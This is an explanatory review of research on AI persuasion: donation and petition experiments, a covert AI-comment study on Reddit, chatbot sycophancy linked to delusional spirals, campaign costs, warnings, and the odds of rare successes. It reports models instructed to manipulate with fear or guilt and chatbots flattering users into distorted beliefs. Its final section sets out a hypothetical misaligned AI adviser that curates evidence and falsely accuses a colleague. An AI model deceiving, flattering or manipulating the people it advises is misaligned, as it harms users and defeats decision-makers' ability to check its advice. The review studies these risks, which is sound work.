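In a fundraising experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The 2,888 participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Talking with the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence (95 per cent interval 16.6 to 26.0) relative to a neutral chat, and talking with a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

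Six more people in every hundred gave something after talking with the AI than after talking with a canvasser, and those who gave donated 12.9 pence more on average. (The second comparison is less clean than the first, because the AI may have attracted a different kind of donor.)

The firm's real donors had given about £36 each. The experiment limited donations to £1, so someone the conversation had made willing to donate £5,000 would look the same as someone willing to donate only £1.

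Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* used a more demanding comparison. Its 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India either talked with Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of cards that also favoured one side. They could then make two kinds of commitment.

| Subject | Commitment without money | Commitment with money |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Signing a petition: AI had a clear effect | Donating part of a bonus: no clear effect |
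| Finance | Seeing a financial adviser: no clear effect | Investing part of a bonus: AI had a clear effect |
| Health | Seeing a health adviser: no clear effect | Paying for a trial of a supplement: no clear effect |

The researchers had invented the charities, investment funds and supplements, but participants learned this only at the end. The mixed results suggest that success with one kind of action doesn't reliably predict success with another. For the petition measure, participants saw a petition that matched their final view, and a signature counted only if it supported the model's side. Changing people's opinions could therefore raise the count without making anyone more willing to sign a petition.

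Some participants talked with a version of the model told to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. On policy questions, 30.3 per cent of its replies contained such techniques, compared with 8.8 per cent when the model was given only a goal. The more manipulative version was not significantly better at changing beliefs about policy or at getting signatures.

*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found AI about as persuasive as people overall, but weaker at changing people's intentions than their attitudes. The petition experiments show that AI can still substantially affect behaviour when the action takes a minute and people can take it straight after the conversation.

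### A covert experiment on Reddit

The participants in these experiments had all agreed to take part in a study, but researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI on people who did not know they were in one. From November 2024 to March 2025, they posted AI-written comments in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster can award a "delta" to a reply that makes them reconsider or change their view.

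*Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract written before the experiment ended, describes three kinds of comments, which the researchers assigned to posts at random. For generic comments, the models saw only the post. For personalized comments, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each comment, the system generated 16 candidates, and a language model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the comments for harmful content.

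| Comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval | Percentile among individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18% | 13% to 25% | 99th |
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% | 98th |
| Trained on successful comments | 9% | 5% to 14% | 88th |
| Ordinary users' comments | 3% | 2% to 3% | not applicable |

Only the three AI conditions can be properly compared, because only they were randomly assigned. The personalized comments did about one percentage point better than the generic ones. If the groups were equal in size, the interval for that difference is about −7 to +10 points, which is compatible with both the small gains from personalization in surveys and much larger ones.

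Human users chose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in, so their 3 per cent is a weak baseline. It counts an offhand question as much as a careful argument, whereas each AI comment was the best of 16. Experienced users are a fairer comparison, and among active users who had previously earned at least 30 deltas, the personalized comments still ranked in the 98th percentile.

The rates are less certain because the researchers excluded every post that was later deleted, leaving 478 of the 1,061 posts the AI accounts had commented on. If none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, the rate for personalized comments falls from 18 to about 8 per cent. That is still well above the human rate, which the same correction might also lower.

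The AI's rank in the 99th percentile means that its average success rate was higher than that of almost every individual user, not that it changed anyone's mind by an unusual amount. A poster can award the same delta for abandoning a belief or for conceding a side issue. In the abstract's example, the delta comes with thanks for raising factors the poster had ignored. More than four in five personalized comments earned no delta, even on a forum where people go to have their views challenged.

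The university's ethics committee had approved the experiment, and the team planned to tell the forum once it was over. The posters had no chance to consent to the experiment or to having a model infer their personal details. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university. After widespread criticism, the researchers decided not to publish the full study, so others can't examine the missing posts or see how much the successful comments changed people's views.

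### How often do users show signs of serious trouble?

Journalists and doctors have described people who, during long periods of intense chatbot use, came to believe that they had made a revolutionary discovery or that a conspiracy was watching them. Two developers have estimated how often possible signs of such problems occur.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates based on ChatGPT traffic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's chatbot during one week in December 2025.

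| Source | Sign | Rate | Out of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | users active in a week |
| OpenAI | Possible psychosis or mania | 0.01% | messages |
| OpenAI | Possibly heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | users active in a week |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% | conversations |
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | conversations |
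| Sharma and colleagues | Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | conversations |

The figures of 0.07 and 0.076 per cent are similar only by coincidence. OpenAI's 0.07 per cent is the share of users who showed symptoms, while the other study's 0.076 per cent is the share of conversations with "severe potential". That label describes what the chatbot did, and it covers making up information as well as confirming delusions.

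With more than 800 million weekly users, OpenAI's rates mean that about 560,000 people show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week and 1.2 million show possibly unhealthy attachment, as the technology newsletter Platformer calculated. Over a year, the share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania could range from 0.07 per cent, if the same people show signs every week, to about 3.6 per cent, if they are different people every week.

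When a rate is this low, false alarms can easily outnumber real cases. Suppose that 100 people in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector finds 90 of them but also wrongly flags 6 in every 10,000 of the others. It will flag about 690 people, or 0.07 per cent, and about 600 of them will be false alarms. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI acknowledges the same problem and says its estimates could change substantially.

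Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, such as thanking Claude for opening their eyes and then acting on the belief. They found such signs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, or about 720. In one group of around 50, users had come to believe, for example, that the police were watching them or that a dead person was alive and stalking them. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended. The rate of 0.018 per cent, or about 270 conversations, includes people who sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude and regretted it.

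The researchers think their rates are probably too low, since few people return to a conversation to report that it harmed them. But misclassification could make the rates too high. In a validation test, the classifier's severity ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95 per cent of the time, although one level can be the difference between a moderate case and a severe one.

The rates may also have changed since 2025. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesirable replies by 65 per cent in difficult conversations about mental health. But *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer chatbots on 677 conversation histories from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and found that the chatbots still behaved in ways typical of such spirals. Both results measure what the models write, so they don't show how many people come to harm.

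### Agreement over thousands of messages

In the experiments, a model was instructed to persuade someone and had a few minutes to do it. The severe cases mostly involve long use, and nobody had told the chatbot to change the person's mind. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated as having moderate or severe potential to distort reality, the most common mechanism was *sycophancy*, in which a chatbot agrees with or flatters the user. The chatbot rarely made things up outright. Typically, the user asked it to confirm a suspicion, it did, and the user built a larger theory on that confirmation.

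In separate feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort reality than to conversations in general. A developer that trained a model only on such ratings could make the problem worse without intending to influence anybody.

A chatbot that confirms a person's beliefs also avoids the resistance that persuasion can provoke. Wardle and colleagues read transcripts from the 2024 experiments in which a chatbot argued against people's conspiracy theories, and found that resistance was central among the participants most invested in their theory. One told the chatbot that it interpreted everything as "sunshine and rainbows".

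*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chat records of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, or about 20,600 messages per person, compared with about 14 in a typical persuasion experiment. A language model labelled 15.5 per cent of the users' messages as delusional, and the chatbot presented itself as having feelings or consciousness in 21.2 per cent of its messages. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

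Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest as after other messages. Romantic interest might keep people talking, or people who are already deeply involved might be more likely to express it.

The length of a conversation could matter even if every statement the chatbot makes is true. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a chatbot can cause a delusional spiral by selecting only the facts that support what the user already suspects. As an illustration, suppose someone gives an idea a 5 per cent chance of being true, and each reply adds a fact that multiplies the odds by 1.2. A single reply would have almost no measurable effect in a survey, but if the person doesn't notice that the chatbot is leaving out the contrary facts, they will give the idea a 16 per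 cent chance after seven replies and a 99 per cent chance after forty.

But repeated conversation does not usually have such an effect. Carrillo and colleagues had 770 Italians talk with a model about the same topic, such as climate change, once a week for four weeks, with ten exchanges each time. Their convictions stayed largely stable, though some people seemed more susceptible, especially those who trusted AI more. Forty exchanges are far fewer than in the logs of Moore and colleagues, and discussing climate change in a study is different from encouraging someone's private theory about themselves.

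### The missing control group

None of these records shows how many people would have had the same problems without a chatbot. The 19 logs come from people selected because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how often heavy use ends that way. The Human Line Project, a support organization, has documented almost 300 cases, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. That count doesn't give a rate either, because nobody knows how many cases the organization missed or how many people used chatbots as heavily without harm.

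The developers' rates have denominators but lack a comparison. People had psychotic episodes long before chatbots existed, and some of the people who have them today use ChatGPT. Delusions also tend to involve the technology of their time. Moore and colleagues cite a work from 1919 about patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. A chatbot may cause a delusion, worsen one that had already begun, or only give it a subject, and transcripts of all three could look much the same.

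Comparing heavy users with light users doesn't establish whether heavy use causes harm. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* describes a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely or unwell may have used it more.

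Developers could get much better evidence by giving a safety update to a random half of users first, then comparing how often the two groups show signs of psychosis or mania over the next week. If the usual rate is 0.07 per cent and the update lowers it by a fifth, about half a million users in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is far more people than any persuasion experiment has recruited, but the two groups together would be about one in 800 of ChatGPT's weekly users. Because both groups would use a chatbot, the test could not show how users would fare without one. It could still show whether a chatbot's behaviour causes some of these rare outcomes, provided that the system for detecting signs of psychosis or mania works equally well in both groups.

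## Does cheap individual dialogue make rare, high-impact persuasion more likely?

Cheap individual dialogue probably makes rare, high-impact persuasion more likely, but by much less than you would expect from the falling cost of a conversation. A language model can argue with one more person for a few cents, but getting that person to take part still costs dollars. And it was already worth paying people a lot to persuade the few whose decisions matter most.

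The argument for expecting more extreme outcomes runs as follows:

1. A conversation persuades people more than a fixed message does.
2. The cost of holding a conversation has collapsed.
3. Persuaders can therefore make a very large number of attempts.
4. A few successes matter far more than all the others.
5. So successes with very large consequences become more frequent.

The weakest link is the move from cheap conversations to many conversations, because every conversation needs a willing listener.

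### Does a conversation beat a message?

On average, a conversation persuades people more than a written message does. In the British experiments of 2025, reading a message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. But Hackenburg and colleagues assigned people to talk or to read, and someone scrolling through a phone is far more likely to glance at a paragraph than to spend nine minutes in a debate. Conversations therefore have the larger total effect only if more than two people will talk for every three who will read.

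The comparison might have a different result for very large effects. People who choose a long conversation may be unusually open to changing their minds, and none of these experiments compared how often the two formats produced such large effects.

### What does it cost to persuade one voter?

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into exposure and acceptance. A voter has to receive a message before they can accept or reject it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because they pay people to receive the message. The researchers measured acceptance in two experiments with 10,417 people, then ran small recruitment campaigns to find out what exposure costs.

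In one experiment, participants either talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants or watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for it. Each method persuaded about 13 in every 100 people immediately, and about 5 in every 100 were still persuaded a month later. The other experiment compared a newer Claude model with 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on three issues, and again the AI had no advantage.

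The cost of persuading one voter is the cost of one conversation or view divided by the chance that it has a lasting effect. For example, a conversation with a paid survey participant cost $2.39. If each conversation had a 5% chance of a lasting effect, persuading one voter would cost about $48.

| Method | Cost of one conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect (people per hundred) | Cost per persuaded voter |
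|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube video advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chat, recruited by a Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chat, recruited by a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chat with a paid survey participant | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

Almost all the money went on getting people to take part in the conversations. Computing cost about 5 cents per conversation, so making it free would cut the cost per persuaded voter by just $1.

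AI looks cheaper than advertising in this table, but that result depends on how much of each effect is assumed to survive outside a survey, where nobody has to pay attention. Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole effect and that the video would keep only 1 per cent. They had asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners about the video, and 1 per cent was the lowest answer. The median was 14 per cent and the highest was 60 per cent.

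With the median answer, the video would persuade 0.7 people per hundred, for about $7 each. The table also uses the $50 per thousand views that practitioners reported from the 2024 election, while Google's figures were between $2.70 and $8.10. Even at $50, the cheapest chat costs less per person persuaded than the video only if it keeps at least 48 times as large a share of its survey effect as the video does. Chen and colleagues present this as a bounding exercise and acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect. The calculation is good evidence about the price of getting people's attention, but it doesn't establish that AI persuades people more cheaply.

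The comparison favors chatbots more when they use newer models. In the August 2025 experiment that Chen and colleagues published in 2026, conversations about the same tuition policy had about 1.5 times the immediate effect of a campaign video. If the lasting effect grew in the same proportion, $48 would fall to $32. The chatbots also argued the assigned side in every conversation, so refusals did not raise the cost.

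The drop in cost is much clearer when the alternative is a human conversation. For their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues paid randomly chosen members of the public £12 an hour to persuade people, and professional canvassers £140 an hour. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, which at those rates costs £2.80 or £33 in wages, excluding the time between conversations. Cheap dialogue therefore saves far more when it replaces canvassing than when it replaces advertising, which already cost only a few cents per person.

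### Few people choose to debate a chatbot

The Meta advertisement that offered $1 reached 8,253 people. Only 73 of them, or 0.9 per cent, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. (The $53 in the table also counts people who wrote only one. Without them, the figure would be about $73.)

At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. These estimates may be too high. A university ran the advertisements, and Chen and colleagues note that people tend to respond more readily to universities than to other sponsors. The people who came from Meta also engaged less with the chatbot than survey participants did. Willing listeners are easier to find on survey sites, but the one the team used had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to all of them would yield about 5,500 votes.

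Hackenburg and colleagues call voluntary engagement a critical bottleneck. Their participants usually talked longer than they had to, so people who have started a political conversation may be willing to continue it. But the participants had signed up to answer surveys for money. Outside a survey, a persuader also has to get past the identity checks and spam controls of the platform the target uses.

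Some people may refuse a conversation because they dislike the approach itself. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) tested this with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Participants thought of an issue that mattered to them, then read a description of political outreach by either a human or an AI, intended either to inform or to persuade. The study reports that they reacted more negatively when the outreach used AI and when it aimed to persuade. They might react differently to a real message, though.

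The bottleneck matters less when people start the conversation themselves. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that about half of American adults use chatbots and that millions turn to them for election information. Some voters in the 2026 midterms asked AI to research their ballot and to help them choose a candidate, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). Campaigns are also trying to reach people where they already talk. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes experiments with AI text messaging, mainly to hear from more voters but sometimes to persuade them.

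A campaign has to pay to attract people to its chatbot, while a company with hundreds of millions of users already has an audience, as does anyone who gains control of the company's model. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could influence political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Few persuaders can therefore use cheap dialogue at a very large scale, and those few have a lot to lose if users discover the persuasion. The evidence that they would succeed is also weak so far. In Kalla's 2026 experiment, eight weeks of covert AI persuasion had little effect on political views.

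### Reach, engagement, effect and retention

A simple multiplication shows how much each part of the process contributes:

persuaded people = people reached × share who engage × effect × retention.

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the size of the gain from personalization. Suppose a campaign reaches a million people and 1 per cent of them have a conversation. The conversation wins over 8.5 people in every hundred, and 40 per cent of them stay persuaded. That makes

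1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.085 × 0.4 = 340 people.

| Change to the campaign | People persuaded |
|---|---|
| None | 340 |
| Personalization raises the effect from 8.5 to 8.93 | 357 |
| The campaign reaches 5 per cent more people | 357 |
| The share who engage rises from 1 to 2 per cent | 680 |
| Every conversation persuades permanently | 10,000 |

The gain from personalization is the British estimate, counting each point on the agreement scale as one person per hundred. It has the same effect as reaching 5 per cent more people, here 50,000. Even a perfect persuader would win over only 1 per cent of the people the campaign reaches, because the other 99 per cent don't talk to it.

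The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that exposure to digital content tends to vary far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure, so differences in exposure explain more of the total impact.

Personalization could increase engagement more than persuasion. Someone might ignore a general invitation to discuss politics but answer a question about the hospital they use. The experiments could not detect this because their participants had already agreed to talk. Jacob Teeny, a marketing researcher, expects AI to bring an "industrialization of influence" by making individual tailoring cheap. But Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), an article about Teeny's work, notes that for now AI is more useful for choosing who sees an advertisement than for personalizing its message.

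### What a short warning can do

A warning of a few sentences can greatly weaken a conversation's persuasive effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, published in September 2026, reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking with a model, some participants read that language models can sound confident while being wrong or unbalanced, that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

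Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in one experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the other. Those who had read the warning changed their views 48.1 per cent less than those who had not, with an interval from 36.8 to 59.5 per cent. Also telling some participants in the second experiment which side the model would argue for made no clear difference. Trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which could easily be chance.

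The size of the reduction is less certain than the narrow interval suggests. In points, the warning reduced opinion change by about 2.1, and people without the warning moved by an average of 8.4, so the reduction would be a quarter. The percentage and the averages in points weight the topics differently, and the 8.4 is very imprecise (interval 0.5 to 16.3).

Drift could make the measured percentage too low, because every group had a persuasive conversation. If people without a warning move 8 points, and 2 of those points come from drift, then a warning that removes 4 points halves the measured change but eliminates two thirds of the persuasion.

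Knowing a persuader's motive seems to protect people better than knowing that the persuader is a machine. In the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that presented itself as human was no more persuasive than one that said it was AI. Suspecting bias may work like being warned about a motive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that models are less persuasive when people see them as politically biased.

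Participants read the warning just before the conversation. A hostile persuader would not provide one, so it would have to come from the platform, the developer or a lesson at school, and the experiments did not test whether it still works weeks later. The experiments also measured the warning's average effect, so it may have protected the people who would otherwise have changed their views most more than it protected others, or not at all. In Canada, people who trusted AI more changed their views more, and they may also be the most likely to dismiss a warning about it.

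### When one success is enough

A campaign that needs 50,000 votes depends on the average effect of its conversations. Other persuaders need only one success, and cheap attempts are worth far more to them. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For illustration, let p be 1 in 10,000. A persuader who makes a hundred attempts has about a 1 per cent chance of at least one success. The chance rises to 63 per cent with ten thousand attempts and to more than 99 per cent with fifty thousand, even though no single conversation is more persuasive.

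This calculation is valid only if the attempts are independent, but attempts often fail for the same reason. They may all use the same model and the same argument, or run into the same company rule. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the approach can work on anyone at all, in which case each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success; otherwise, every attempt fails. The average chance per attempt is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of at least one success cannot exceed 10 per cent, however many attempts are made.

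Detection imposes a similar limit. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the whole effort and ending it, which is ten times its chance of success. The chance of succeeding before being exposed is then at most 1 in 11, however many attempts the persuader makes. In general, if p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and d is the chance that it leads to exposure, the limit is p / (p + d).

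| Attempts | Independent attempts | Shared reasons for failure | Exposure ends the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |

With a hundred attempts, neither complication matters much. With ten thousand, each removes most of the advantage of cheapness.

Ten thousand attempts produce one success on average in both of the first two cases, so shared failures don't make society safer on average. When failures are shared, nine in ten efforts of that size produce no successes, and the other produces about ten. Extreme outcomes therefore arrive in clusters, which makes a quiet period less reassuring. Detection does reduce the average, because it stops later attempts.

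This makes detection a better defence than warnings when a persuader needs only one success. If a warning halves the chance of success per attempt, the chance that at least one of ten thousand independent attempts succeeds falls from 63 to 39 per cent, but doubling the number of attempts brings it back to 63 per cent. Exposure limits the overall chance of success, and extra attempts can't raise that limit unless the persuader can start again under another name.

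### Are the most important people easier to reach?

Making many attempts helps a persuader most when any one of thousands of people could produce the outcome, such as employees who all have access to the same confidential records. It helps much less when the decision belongs to a few particular people. If twelve people decide, ten thousand attempts to persuade them would not be independent. Attempts on the same person would share most of their reasons for failure, and each would give that person another chance to become suspicious. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, people followed Claude's advice less after catching it arguing for a wrong answer.

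The value of the target matters too. An attempt is worth making when p × V is greater than its cost, where p is the chance of success and V is what success is worth to the persuader. If the cost falls to a fiftieth, so does the smallest V that justifies trying. But companies and governments already pay lobbyists to spend months on a single minister. Cheaper dialogue adds little for such targets, because the cost of conversation wasn't preventing attempts to persuade them.

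AI dialogue makes it worthwhile to target people who have some influence, but too little to justify many hours of a human persuader's time. These people far outnumber ministers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a shortage of human workers has historically limited scams and coercive influence campaigns, and AI removes much of that limit. The increase in high-impact persuasion is therefore more likely to be many moderately serious cases than a few that change history.

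The other side can use the same tools. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that small charities and activists could use cheap dialogue against richer rivals. In an election, two equally strong persuaders may largely cancel each other out. That protection fails when one side talks privately to a single decision-maker without the other's knowledge.

### How persuasive could AI become?

Some writers argue that AI could have great influence even if it were only slightly more persuasive than people. A model can apply a small advantage in millions of conversations, while a good human persuader gets tired and can talk to only one person at a time. This argument doesn't require extreme effects in single conversations, but it relies heavily on persuaders being able to make a very large number of attempts, and the evidence is weakest for that step.

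AI's modest lead over champion debaters in the 2026 experiments fits this view. So far, AI seems to be more persuasive because it can supply more information, and there is no sign of a new kind of influence that people can't resist.

Other writers expect much stronger persuasion from future systems that are highly capable and *misaligned*, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. In a typical scenario, a politician has relied on an AI adviser for years and has usually regretted ignoring it. The adviser also summarises the politician's reading and drafts the staff's reports. If it then falsely accuses a colleague, the politician may believe the accusation even without a brilliant argument, because the adviser has a good record and has selected the evidence the politician sees for and against it. The system needs to succeed only occasionally, so the people checking it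 have to be alert every time.

These writers argue that persuasion doesn't have to begin by attracting a stranger's attention, because someone who consults an adviser all day already gives it their attention. They also reject the single conversation as the right unit of measurement. The experiments are little help on this point because their chats were short.

There are reasonable objections to this scenario. Human advisers have always had biases and private aims, and political systems have usually survived them. A politician can consult rival advisers, and competing AI systems might expose each other's lies, unless they work together or the politician hears from only one. AI may also have less room to surpass humans at persuasion than at mathematics or programming, since humans have always practiced influencing one another and resisting influence. The strength of these objections depends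 on whether decision-makers can still check the advice they receive. If they can't follow the reasoning behind it, and lose out to competitors whenever they ignore it, the comparison with human advisers no longer holds.

Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that many people overestimated generative AI's influence on the 2024 elections. They accept that conversations with models can change opinions in experiments. They mainly dispute that cheap content will lead to many successful attempts at persuasion, because voters have limited attention and tend to rely on a few sources they already trust.

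*Don't Panic (Yet)* draws on a large body of campaign research. One study exposed about 1.7 million persuadable voters to an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effects. A meta-analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. The paper also cites a survey in which 27 per cent of people trusted generative AI for political news and information, but only 7 per cent used it for this. The usage figure dates from 2024, and the reports from the 2026 midterms suggest it is now too low. Simon and Altay expect trust to grow as the models become more accurate.

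The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier takes the sceptical case further in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He argues that people are good at working out whom to trust and are, if anything, too hard to influence, and that mass persuasion by politicians, preachers or advertisers almost never changes public opinion much. If people are wary of unfamiliar sources, the chance that any one conversation succeeds, p, may be so small that even millions of cheap conversations produce very few successes.

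The sceptics' evidence is strong on elections, where a persuader needs to move many people. It is weaker on rare outcomes, because an average effect near zero among 1.7 million voters could still include a few hundred people who changed a great deal. People are also less vigilant towards sources that have proved reliable, so their wariness of strangers offers little protection against a trusted adviser. Simon and Altay could therefore be right that chatbots will seldom decide elections, even if one official could make a disastrous decision on a chatbot's advice, as writers who worry about misaligned advisers warn.
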